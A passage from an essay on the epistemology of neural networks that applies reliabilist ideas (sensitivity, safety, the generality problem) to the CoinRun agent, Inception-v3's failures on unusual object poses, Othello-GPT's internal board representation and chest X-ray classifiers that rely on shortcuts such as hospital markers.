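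The network itself contains some relevant facts. Hilton and colleagues point out that a critic could raise its estimate by 2% at the end of a level either by adding 1% for the coin and 1% for a long wall, or by adding 3% for the coin and subtracting 1% for the wall. No ordinary level would reveal the difference, but a wall on its own would raise the first critic's estimate and lower the second's. Training data that fit both readings can still produce a network that clearly favors one, and an experiment can show which. The critic that Langosco and colleagues tested responded to the end of the level and hardly at all to the coin.

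Functional accounts disagree about whether this settles what the state means. A frog will snap at almost any small dark thing that moves past it, including pellets that an experimenter throws. Karen Neander concludes that the frog sees a small, dark, moving thing, because its visual system is built to respond to such things. Millikan says that the frog represents food, because snapping benefited its ancestors by getting them food. On Neander's approach the critic's state is plausibly about the wall, and on Millikan's it is about the coin. The evidence fits Neander's approach better, since her approach doesn't require a belief about coins in a system whose estimate stays the same when the coin is taken away. But an opponent of her approach can fairly reply that all perception works through cues, and that a person who recognizes a friend by her coat has a belief about the friend.

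Whether the agent's state counts as knowledge depends on what the state means. If it means that the wall is near, it is true in both kinds of level, and it seems sensitive, because the critic's estimate is much lower elsewhere. If it means that the coin is near, it is true on ordinary levels, and safe, because the game always puts the coin by the wall there. But it is insensitive, because the state would be the same if the coin were removed and the wall left in place. The always-"occupied" network is likewise safe but insensitive when it watches a car that has been clamped in its bay for a month.

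A spectator who sees only the agent's position might conclude that the coin must be near when the agent reaches the right-hand end. Her situation is similar, except that her belief is clearly about the coin, because she can say so. In an altered level, she would be wrong even if the agent had made no mistake.

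## What counts as an image classifier's method

Whether the coin-seeking agent's belief was sensitive depended on what the agent would have believed by the same method, and reliability is itself a property of methods. The generality problem arises for networks as much as for the woman reading the stopped clock, although their methods have so far seemed easy to name (the camera and its network, or the agent's network reading the screen). An experiment with computer-drawn buses and fire engines shows how much a method's reliability can depend on how the method is described.

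### A school bus from every side

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a Google image classifier that gives every picture one of 1,000 labels. It had learned the labels from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. The team bought 3D computer models of 30 things found on streets, 20 of them vehicles, and drew them with graphics software against a plain background so scenery could not help the classifier.

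The team first tested typical views, with each object upright at one of three distances and turned through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees, which made 36 pictures per object. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs, so it could recognize objects in the drawings. The team then chose poses at random, with any rotation, any position in the camera's view and a wide range of distances. For the median object, only 3.09% of the labels were right. The classifier recognized a school bus from the front with great confidence, but labelled an overturned one a snowplough and a motor scooter doing a wheelie a parachute. Between them, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels.

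Inception-v3 could mislabel an object that had been turned as little as 8 to 10 degrees from a pose it had labelled correctly. Two other classifiers trained on the same photographs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, also failed on more than 99% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3.

The 3% figure depends heavily on how the team drew its sample. A distant bus counted as much as a near one, and most of the correct labels came from near ones. Vehicles on roads are also not seen from every angle equally often. The classifier did far better with ball-like objects, which look much the same from all sides.

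### How later models do

The result no longer describes image recognition today. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), Abbas and Deny tested 38 newer networks and found that accuracy fell by 29.5% on average when objects were in unusual poses. It fell by 14.5% for the best network, which was trained on a very large collection of images.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and machines the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. For each picture, they chose between two labels, so guessing would be right half the time. The machines included both vision-only networks and vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

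| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |

The test was somewhat biased against the machines, because the team chose 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because they had fooled another network. On the other 51, the five vision networks averaged 80%, still well below the people who had time to look. But Gemini did almost as well as those people, and developers have since replaced every vision-language model in the table with a stronger one.

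Some systems still have trouble with unusual viewpoints. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) made 5,000 pictures of each object in a large set, varying the camera, lighting and background. In all 20 standard ImageNet classifiers they tested, the camera's distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences on whether the classifier got the label right. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that nine open-source vision-language models could usually tell that an object had rotated (84.2%) but were close to chance at judging how far. Proprietary models did better but showed the same pattern. However, a model could fail these questions about rotation and still recognize the object.

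Training on several views of the same scene seems to help a great deal. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* reported in 2026 that a network trained this way scored 83.0% on a test of 3D shape perception, compared with 78.9% for people, with scores adjusted so that guessing gets zero. The single-image network it was built on scored 28.5%. So learned systems don't inevitably fail on odd poses. The philosophical question remains for any system that does well on some inputs and badly on others, even if the bad inputs are now harder to find.

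### One output under five descriptions

Suppose Inception-v3 receives a picture of a school bus from the front and correctly labels it "school bus". Assume again that this output expresses a belief. The same event falls under all of these types:

| Description of the method | Share of correct labels |
|---|---|
| Labelling any array of pixels | close to 0% |
| Labelling a street object in any pose | 3.09% |
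| Labelling an ImageNet photograph | 77.45% |
| Labelling a street object in a typical pose | 83.23% |
| Labelling this very image | 100% |

The first figure is so low because most possible combinations of pixel values look like television static. None of the 1,000 labels fits static, and the classifier cannot answer "none of these". The last figure is 100% because a network with fixed weights always gives this picture the same label, and that label happens to be right.

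Even when the description and the range of pictures are settled, "how often is it right?" can have several answers. Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, borrows the terms that statisticians use for yes-or-no tests. Write TP for the buses that get the label "school bus", FN for the buses that don't, and FP for other things that do:

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

Each object's score in the random poses measures recall, because every picture in the batch shows that object. Suppose the classifier is given 1,000 random views of a bus and 29,000 views of other things. If it applies "school bus" to 30 of the bus views and 10 of the others, its recall is 3% but its precision is 75%. Someone who trusts its "school bus" label will usually be right, but she would miss most of the buses if she relied on it to find them. Palermos thinks epistemologists have usually had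 precision in mind when they ask whether someone knows that something is so, while recall matters to someone who wants to know about most or all of the buses.

### The generality problem

Reliabilists have faced this difficulty since the 1970s. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, illustrate it with Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. The chain of events from the light on the leaves to her belief happened only once, so only a type of process that includes it can have a success rate. Her belief came from vision, from classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and from classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since a window is solid. People are generally bad at the last of these, except when the obstruction is transparent. Until reliabilists say which type counts,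 their theory implies nothing about Smith's belief. Conee and Feldman discuss justified belief, but anyone who makes reliability a condition for knowledge also has to choose a type.

Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution. It must be principled, so nobody may pick a type for each case to match the verdict they already hold. Otherwise the theory would be as empty as one that says the "suitable" type of horse wins races, when the only way to tell which horse is suitable is to see which one wins. The types must also lead to defensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified. And the solution must remain reliabilist in spirit. A theory that recognized just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might give sensible verdicts, but they would depend on the notion of evidence rather than on reliability. Conee and Feldman call the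 prospects of meeting these requirements "worse than bleak".

In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa describes two extremes that a solution must avoid. If a type is so narrow that it has only one instance, it is perfectly reliable when that instance is true and perfectly unreliable when it is false. If a type is too broad, it gives careful and careless beliefs the same score. "Labelling this very image" is too narrow, and "labelling any array of pixels" is too broad. "Labelling a street object in a typical pose" sounds about right, but we need a reason for choosing it other than that the classifier labelled the bus correctly.

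### Evidence, statistics and everyday speech

Juan Comesaña proposes that the relevant type is believing p on the basis of evidence e, where e is whatever the belief is actually based on. For a driver who sees a red light over a parking bay, e is the red light. It is less clear what e is for a network. If e is the exact array of pixels, the type covers only identical pictures, and the network's frozen weights give all of them the same label, so every true output comes from a perfectly reliable type. If e is something more general, such as a large yellow shape with a row of windows, the type has many instances and a more informative success rate. But choosing how generally to describe the evidence raises the original problem again. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, also objects that the proposal ignores how the believer gets from the evidence to the belief.

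James Beebe holds that two acts of belief formation can belong to the same relevant type only if they solve the same kind of information-processing problem, use the same procedure, and take place in the same kind of cognitive architecture. Inception-v3's classifications all seem to meet these conditions, because it always assigns one of 1,000 labels to a picture by the same arithmetic in the same network. Its classifications of the front view of the bus and the overturned bus would then belong to one very broad type.

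But Beebe's conditions also allow narrower types, so he adds a statistical test to choose among them. A subgroup K of a type T is statistically relevant if

P(true belief | K) ≠ P(true belief | T)

On Beebe's version of the statistical rule, the type that counts is the broadest one that contains the belief in question and has no statistically relevant subgroups. Distance from the camera would split the classifier's pictures into such subgroups because it affects accuracy, while the day of the week would not. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson found a serious flaw in this rule, which is that any type can be divided into the cases that produced true beliefs and the cases that produced false ones. No division is sharper, so every true belief ends up in a perfectly reliable type and every false one in a perfectly unreliable type. With a frozen network, one could draw up the two lists by running it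 on every picture in a collection. Kampa accepts that the objection defeats Beebe's version but thinks a revised statistical rule can survive it.

Olsson and Martin Jönsson take the relevant type to be the one that people would naturally name. When asked how someone came to believe something, people tend to use the same few verbs, such as "saw", "heard" or "guessed", and Jönsson has experimental evidence of this. For the bus, they might say that the program recognized it from a picture, which is again a broad type. But people probably agree less about machines than about each other. An engineer who knows about the random poses may naturally think of "classifying a standard view" as a separate process, while a passer-by won't. Lyons objects more generally that a theory of this kind explains why people call a belief justified without showing whether it is.

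### Lyons on algorithms and processing variables

Lyons's own proposal starts from the fact that there is more than one way to multiply. One can look up the answer in an enormous table, or start from zero and add the first number as many times as the second number requires. One can also use the school method, which multiplies digit by digit with the help of a small table and then adds the results. All three give the same answers, but they are different algorithms, or step-by-step procedures for getting from input to output. Psychologists distinguish mental processes in the same way. Many think, for example, that people read words aloud by two routes, one that recognizes whole words and one that turns letters into sounds.

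Lyons thinks the algorithm alone is too coarse a classification, because someone may use the same visual procedure in good light and in bad. So he adds what he calls parameters, which are general variables that affect processing in a regular way, such as the lighting, the viewer's mood, how attention is distributed, or the size of the image on the retina. "Processing variables" is a safer name, because in machine learning "parameters" normally means a network's weights. On his account, two acts of belief formation are of the same type if they use the same algorithm and the processing variables have the same values. A variable counts only if there are psychological laws about its effects, so the day of the week presumably doesn't count.

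He also needs a way to avoid dividing algorithms into ever smaller ones, such as one for recognizing dogs and another for recognizing cats. His test is whether damage to the system could remove one ability and leave the other. If no damage could remove a person's ability to recognize dogs without also removing her ability to recognize cats, both abilities rely on a single algorithm.

A frozen network could use different algorithms for different pictures, even though every picture goes through the same multiplications and additions with the same weights. Similarly, a calculator could use a lookup table for small numbers and repeated addition for large ones, with the same wiring for every sum. In a network, the function that turns negative sums into zero switches off different parts for different pictures, so a part that is essential for labelling buses may contribute nothing when the picture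 shows a jellyfish.

The damage test gives mixed results here. Removing the buzzsaw feature from the CoinRun network left the agent's other skills intact, which suggests a partly separate mechanism. But the test can be too easy to pass. A classifier's last layer has a separate row of weights for each label, so deleting the row for "school bus" would remove that label and leave the scores for the other 999 unchanged. Taken literally, the test then finds a separate mechanism for every label, which is the result Lyons designed it to avoid. A defender could reply that recognition happens in earlier layers and this row only converts the result into a score, so the test should be applied to the earlier layers.

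Processing variables carry over to networks more easily. For each picture, Galella and colleagues calculated a margin, the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, which is positive when the classifier is right. The margin shrank as the camera moved away from the object, and it fell sharply when the camera looked from very high or very low. Since this happened in all 20 networks and across many kinds of object, the pattern is at least similar to the laws Lyons has in mind. The front view of the bus would then belong to a type like "classifying an object of about this apparent size, from about this height, with about this tilt", and an overturned bus would belong to another. The first type is close to "labelling a street object in a typical pose", but this time there is a reason for choosing it that doesn't depend on whether the label was right.

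Galella and colleagues found that nearly all the networks recognized footballs in most conditions, and nearly all had trouble with eels. For Lyons, a difference in what a belief is about does not by itself make a difference in method. A less welcome consequence of this view is that a correct "eel" comes from exactly as reliable a process as a correct "football" when the size, height and tilt are the same. Conee and Feldman made a similar complaint about another proposal, pointing out that a giraffe is hard to mistake for anything else, while many people confuse crocodiles with alligators.

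### What training built inside Othello-GPT

To find out whether fixed weights contain one procedure or several, researchers have to examine a network's internal computations. They have done this most thoroughly with a network that takes no images as input. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model received only a list of the squares played so far, without the rules or the board, and its task was to predict a legal next move.

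After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It could not have done this by memorizing games. The team trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

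The team then looked for the board inside the model. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out from the model's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer it was wrong about 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of them when the team applied it to an untrained model. To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues altered the internal numbers x, in small steps, until the probe reported a board on which one disc had changed colour:

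x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the team's target board, and α sets the step size. The team repeated the change in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have restored some of the original information. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, so the representation helped produce them.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a much simpler, linear probe can recover the board if it labels pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board's layout.

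Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager spent part of 2024 reverse-engineering how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board. Their best guess was that it uses many independent rules, each about a small part of the board, rather than a single compact algorithm, though they could not exclude a compact algorithm working alongside the rules. One such rule might be that E3 changes colour if the last move was D3, the opponent has a disc on E3 and the mover has one on F3. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) supports part of this account. Many single units follow short logical rules, and interfering with them changes the model's behaviour in predictable ways, but they work alongside other computation spread across the network.

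Other game-playing networks have learned something more unified. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, represents its own best future moves and in some positions depends on them to choose the next one. Researchers therefore have to examine each network to find out how many procedures its weights contain, and can't infer the number from the fact that the weights are fixed.

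If Othello-GPT uses many local rules, its overall error rate of 0.01% may not apply to a particular prediction. A rule for a common arrangement of discs could be almost perfect while a rule for a rare one fails half the time, and the average would hide this. But the school method of multiplication also depends on dozens of separate facts, such as 7 × 8 = 56, and Lyons counts it as one algorithm. A person who forgot that fact could still do most other multiplications, so his damage test, applied strictly, would count even his own example as several methods. Some further criterion has to determine when many small pieces make up one method.

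### Davies's criterion

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies gave an account of when a system knows a rule, which also offers a suitable criterion for what counts as a classifier's method. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, has applied his account to language models. At one extreme, a system knows a rule explicitly if it stores a statement of the rule and consults it, as old-fashioned expert systems did. At the other, its behavior merely conforms to the rule. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat", and we may not be able to tell from its answers which rule, if either, describes its internal processing. In between is what Davies calls "tacit knowledge", where the system stores no statement of the rule, but the rule describes a structure inside it that causes the behavior.

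More exactly, all the steps from input to output that the rule covers must have a common cause. Davies built on an example from Gareth Evans, who imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, enough for 100 sentences. One speaker has learned each sentence separately, while another has a single inner state for each word. They understand the same sentences, but if an injury destroys the second speaker's state for one name, she loses all ten sentences containing that name.

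Davies doubted that neural networks could meet this standard. Budding argues that language models can. Her evidence includes an experiment in which researchers changed a model's record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin. The model then also wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. The single edit changed many answers together, as one would expect if they had a common cause.

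By this criterion, Othello-GPT has some of the structure one might attribute to it and perhaps lacks the rest. When Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in its internal board, the set of moves it treated as legal changed too, so many of its predictions seem to depend on a single state for each square. But the model may not have tacit knowledge of the general rule that trapped discs change colour. If it uses separate local rules instead, an experimenter could disable one and discs elsewhere would still change colour as before. The model would then have tacit knowledge of many local rules and would only conform to the general one.

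The criterion groups an image classifier's outputs by their causes, whatever the object's pose or the label. Ollikka and colleagues found that vision networks labeled a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while people who saw it for only 40 milliseconds mostly recognized it. They suggest that the networks rely on details and people on overall structure. If so, the detectors that produce a correct label for an upright object probably also produce the wrong one when it is turned. Both labels would then come from the same method, and a reliabilist would have to count both when judging how reliable it is. If recognizing upright buses instead depended on a part of the network that stays inactive when a bus is overturned, there would be two methods, and the failures of one would not count against the other. The suggestion about details is based on a handful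 of pictures, and testing it would require intervening in the classifier, as researchers have done with Othello-GPT.

Tacitly knowing a rule is also different from knowing what is in front of the camera. A classifier could have a single inner structure that links yellow boxes to the label "school bus", and so tacitly know that rule, but still be wrong about the yellow box in front of the camera.

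### The range over which a method is scored

Even if we choose the broadest answer and say that Inception-v3 has one method, that method has no success rate until we decide which pictures to include. Conee and Feldman treat this decision as separate from choosing the type, and so does Lyons. "Any pose" and "typical poses" can be read as two ranges of pictures for the same method. The distinction matters because the range can change while the network stays the same. If an insurance company took a classifier from a motorway camera and used it to sort photographs of crashed vehicles, the method would be the same, but overturned buses would become common.

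Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher who works on AI, argues that reliability should be measured over a small range around the actual case. His argument is about users, such as someone who cannot see a picture but believes an AI system's report that it contains a dog. Over all possible inputs the system is unreliable, because most arrays of pixels are nonsense and it gets many odd but realistic pictures wrong. Patterns in the world can also change after training, as shopping habits did in the pandemic. Yet he thinks that people plainly can form justified beliefs by relying on a well-tested system for the kind of task it does well.

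Buijsman argues that most accounts of process types do not let us explain this by giving the user a narrower method, such as "believing the system when the picture is an ordinary one". The user's only evidence is always that the system said so, and her thinking follows the same steps whether the hidden picture is ordinary or strange. Beebe's statistical test would separate the two kinds of picture, but it keeps dividing until each group contains only true or only false beliefs. So the explanation has to narrow the range instead of the method.

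An obvious candidate for the range is normal circumstances. Peter Graham holds that a process should be reliable in the conditions in which it acquired its function, whether by evolution or by learning. For a network, these seem to be the conditions represented in its training data. Buijsman objects that the data may leave out normal cases. If a set of photographs contains no tipped-over scooters, we conclude that the set is incomplete, not that such scooters are abnormal. The designers' intentions are no better as a standard, because designers may hope for far more than their system can do, or may underestimate it, as Buijsman thinks OpenAI did with its language model GPT-3.

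The everyday idea of what is normal does not solve the problem either. Buijsman cites a study in which systems that classified faces by gender were around 99% accurate for white men, but accuracy was as low as 65.3% for the group a system classified worst. All of these people have normal faces. A single score for normal faces would understate how well the systems did on white men and hide how badly they did on others.

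He therefore proposes restricting the range to cases where the system's output is, or ought to be, similar in content to the actual one, and among those, to inputs that are similar to the actual input and could plausibly occur. The success must also not be accidental, which he thinks training can ensure, though he leaves a full account of accidental success for later. The restriction on content solves the problem with the eels, because a correct "eel" is now scored against other eels and other outputs of "eel", and it does worse than a correct "football".

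The restriction on inputs can distinguish between two correct outputs from the same network. When Ollikka and colleagues turned objects by only 10 degrees from their usual pose, the five vision networks still got between 91.1% and 100% right. But when Alcorn and colleagues started from randomly sampled poses that Inception-v3 had happened to get right, turns of about that size could be enough to make it fail. The networks and tests differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a classifier is nearly always right about a bus that is upright or close to it, while a correct label for an oddly tilted bus may be an isolated success.

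Much depends on how similarity is measured. Buijsman mentions a formula that adds up the differences between two inputs, number by number, after adjusting for how much each number usually varies. This can be misleading for pixels, because moving a bus slightly to one side changes thousands of pixel values but barely changes the scene. Measuring the object's angle and distance makes more sense, but the network never receives those quantities, and someone has to decide that they are the right ones.

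### From the user's belief to the network's

Part of this argument does not apply to the network's own belief. The user's method has to be broad because she receives only a word, which is the same whatever the picture was like. The network receives the picture, so its processing can differ between an upright and an overturned bus, either because different parts of the network are active or because variables such as apparent size have different values. The network may therefore have a narrower method, in which case its success on ordinary pictures can be explained without restricting the range.

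The premise that people can form justified beliefs by trusting a well-tested system doesn't support a local range for the network either. The premise is plausible because otherwise nobody could learn anything from such systems. But a person could learn from a thermometer even if the thermometer knew nothing, so the premise doesn't show whether the network's own beliefs are justified. A local range needs a different reason, such as the idea that failures on pictures quite unlike this one shouldn't count against what the network gets right here.

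Buijsman's restriction on inputs, however, suits the network rather well, because it compares the actual picture with similar ones, and that picture is the network's input. The user never sees the picture. Two users who see the same thing on their screens, have the same evidence and trust the system equally could therefore differ in whether they are justified, because one hidden picture shows a bus upright and the other shows it at an odd angle. Reliabilists accept that justification can depend on facts the believer has no access to, but others will find this hard to believe.

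A local range can be too narrow, whoever the believer is. If it contains only a single picture, every correct output counts as perfectly reliable. Lyons gives the example of someone who "multiplies" by adding and so gets two times two right. Nobody would call adding a reliable way to multiply two by two. Buijsman answers that the range must have a reasonable minimum size and must be fixed before anyone checks where the method succeeds, but he does not say how large it should be. For the bus, a range of 10 degrees either way would include almost no errors, while a range covering every pose would consist almost entirely of errors.

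## A chest X-ray classifier that relies on the wrong feature

A classifier's reliability depends on the images over which it is measured, and for a medical classifier those images change whenever another hospital starts using it. The same network can be right about nearly every X-ray from the hospitals that supplied its training data and do much worse elsewhere. Often the cause is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it elsewhere. A letter in the corner of a chest X-ray may be a shortcut, as the end wall was for finding the coin in CoinRun.

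### Covid detectors and the edges of the film

In 2020 several teams reported networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built detectors in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The Covid-positive films came from an online collection of 408, gathered from journal figures and websites. The 112,120 negative films came from a single American hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. A detector could therefore separate the positive films from the negative ones using any systematic difference between the two sources, even one unrelated to the lungs.

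DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive film gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The detector's AUC was 0.992 on new films from the sources used in training but 0.76 on films from the region of Valencia in Spain, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The AUC fell even further for detectors trained on the Spanish films, from 0.995 on Spanish films to 0.70 on the others. The team had expected the Spanish films to make better training data, because the positive and negative ones came from the same region.

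Simpler networks showed the same gap. The team also considered whether the gap arose because the two collections involved different tasks, since published X-rays tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish X-rays were labelled using laboratory tests. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid in it.

The researchers computed saliency maps, which score each pixel of a film by how much it contributes to the classifier's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, arrows drawn on the films, and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. The researchers then trained other networks to redraw negative films to look positive, and positive films to look negative. These networks made the lungs whiter or darker, as a radiologist would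 expect, but they also frequently added or removed markers and changed the borders.

Finally, the team edited films by hand and ran them through a detector again. It gives its output as log odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of Covid:

| Edit | Log odds before and after | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film gets the marker from a negative film | 10.00 → 4.37 | over 99.9% → 98.8% |
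| Negative film gets the marker from a positive film | −13.86 → −0.01 | one in a million → 49.8% |
| Shoulders in a negative film moved to the top corners, where positive films tend to have them | −11.24 → −4.77 | 1 in 76,000 → 1 in 120 |

As a control, the researchers randomly swapped patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps lowered the output as much as the first edit did, and only about four in 1,000 raised it as much as either of the others. Each row describes a single film, so the table doesn't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis. But in the second row, a letter moved the detector's output from a near-certain negative to an even chance of infection, even though the lungs are still those of an uninfected person.

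DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of Covid. Half of the performance disappeared at other hospitals, and some of the rest may have come from features such as the patient's sex, which networks can recognize almost as well at a new hospital. If more men than women are infected at both hospitals, a detector can use sex to predict Covid at both, and a test on outside films won't expose the shortcut. DeGrave told his university's computing school that a detector might similarly judge that a patient is elderly and infer that Covid is more likely, a shortcut he called "not wrong per se" (Allen School, 2021). He also thought that these detectors were rarely or never used clinically.

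### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

An earlier study had isolated one cause of the problem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. (Part of the difference came from the labels, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports also counted cases where a radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.) They trained a network on films from Mount Sinai and the NIH and tested it on new ones:

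| Test films | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked only by hospital | 0.861 |

The last row gives the score from ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without using a network or the content of the films. That score is still higher than the network's score within either hospital. The network did best on the mixed films because there it could gain from telling the hospitals apart, which doesn't help when all the films come from one hospital.

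A second network, trained only to identify which hospital a film came from, was correct for 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. It relied heavily on the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but covering these would not have solved the problem. When the team divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Networks could also distinguish films from Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department perfectly. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

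To test whether the unequal rates of pneumonia caused the problem, the team drew samples of 10,000 patients from each training hospital and varied only how the cases were divided between them. When 5% of the patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 on films from the training hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals' films and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Anyone who looked only at the results from the training hospitals would therefore have chosen the network that did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 films there showed pneumonia, but the experiment is strong evidence that the imbalance led the network to rely on which hospital a film came from.

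### A classifier that reads only the marker

Real networks mix shortcuts with signs of disease, so it helps to consider one that uses nothing but a shortcut. Suppose 500 sick and 500 healthy patients have chest X-rays, and a hospital marker appears on the films of 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. A classifier outputs "sick" if it detects the marker and "healthy" otherwise. It is right about 450 of the sick and 450 of the healthy, which makes it 90% accurate. Its accuracy at other hospitals depends on how they use markers and how many of their patients are sick:

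| 1,000 patients at | Sick patients | Correct outputs | Sick patients detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training hospital | 500 | 900 | 450 |
| A hospital that marks every film | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| A hospital that marks every film | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A hospital that marks no films | 100 | 900 | 0 |

When every film has the marker, the classifier outputs "sick" for everyone, so its accuracy equals the share of patients who are sick. The accuracy in the last row is more misleading, because it is 90%, as it was in training, even though the classifier misses every sick patient.

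Suppose the training hospital has two X-ray rooms, only one of them uses the marker, and patients go to the room nearer their home. There has been an outbreak in the part of town near the room with the marker. A sick woman's film has the marker, and the classifier correctly outputs "sick". If her lungs had been clear, she would still have gone to that room, her film would still have had the marker, and the classifier would still have output "sick". Its belief about her is therefore insensitive. All its other correct beliefs are insensitive too, including the 450 about healthy patients, since a healthy man without a marker would have got the same output if he had been ill.

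The box that always displayed "occupied" over a parking bay was also insensitive, but its insensitivity was easy to detect because it never displayed anything else. This classifier gives different answers for different patients, and its answers usually match their health. But we can't infer from this what it would have output for the same patient in a different state of health.

Whether the classifier's belief is sensitive depends on more than the figures of 90% and 10%. Suppose instead that the marker belongs to a portable scanner, which staff bring to patients who are too ill to walk to the radiology department. (Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable scanners.) If the woman had been well, she would have walked there and her film would have had no marker, so the classifier's belief may be sensitive. It is in effect detecting the staff's judgement that she is ill. But if, without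 pneumonia, she would have been in bed with heart failure, the staff would still have brought the scanner, and a diagnosis of pneumonia based on the marker would be insensitive.

Chest drains are a real example. When air escapes around a lung and makes it collapse, doctors often insert a drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), an older network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The network's belief that a patient with a drain has a collapsed lung may well be sensitive, since nobody would have inserted the drain into a healthy chest. But the belief fails Nozick's other condition, adherence, because the network might have missed the same collapsed lung an hour earlier, before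 the drain was inserted. Zech and colleagues warn that such a network could miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients haven't yet been treated and a diagnosis would be most useful.

### Whether current models still use shortcuts

Newer medical models still use shortcuts, although the evidence is stronger for some kinds than for others. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* describes similar findings about drains for several models trained to match images with text. Other known shortcuts in medicine include the make of an MRI scanner and the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025).

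*RoentMod* (2025) introduced a program that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray. The researchers added one disease to X-rays that showed none and recorded how existing models changed their scores for other diseases. Every model they tested changed its scores, including large "foundation" models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the scores for hernia. Some of this may be reasonable, because diseases occur together and a doctor who finds one has reason to suspect another. The program may also have altered more of the X-ray than intended. The researchers write only that the models "likely" use shortcuts.

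Erasing a disease from an image tests sensitivity more directly than adding one, because the rest of the image stays the same. If a model still reports a lesion after it has been erased, its first answer was probably insensitive to the lesion, unless other signs of the disease remain. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports such answers. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) report in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* that some of these models can even do without the image.

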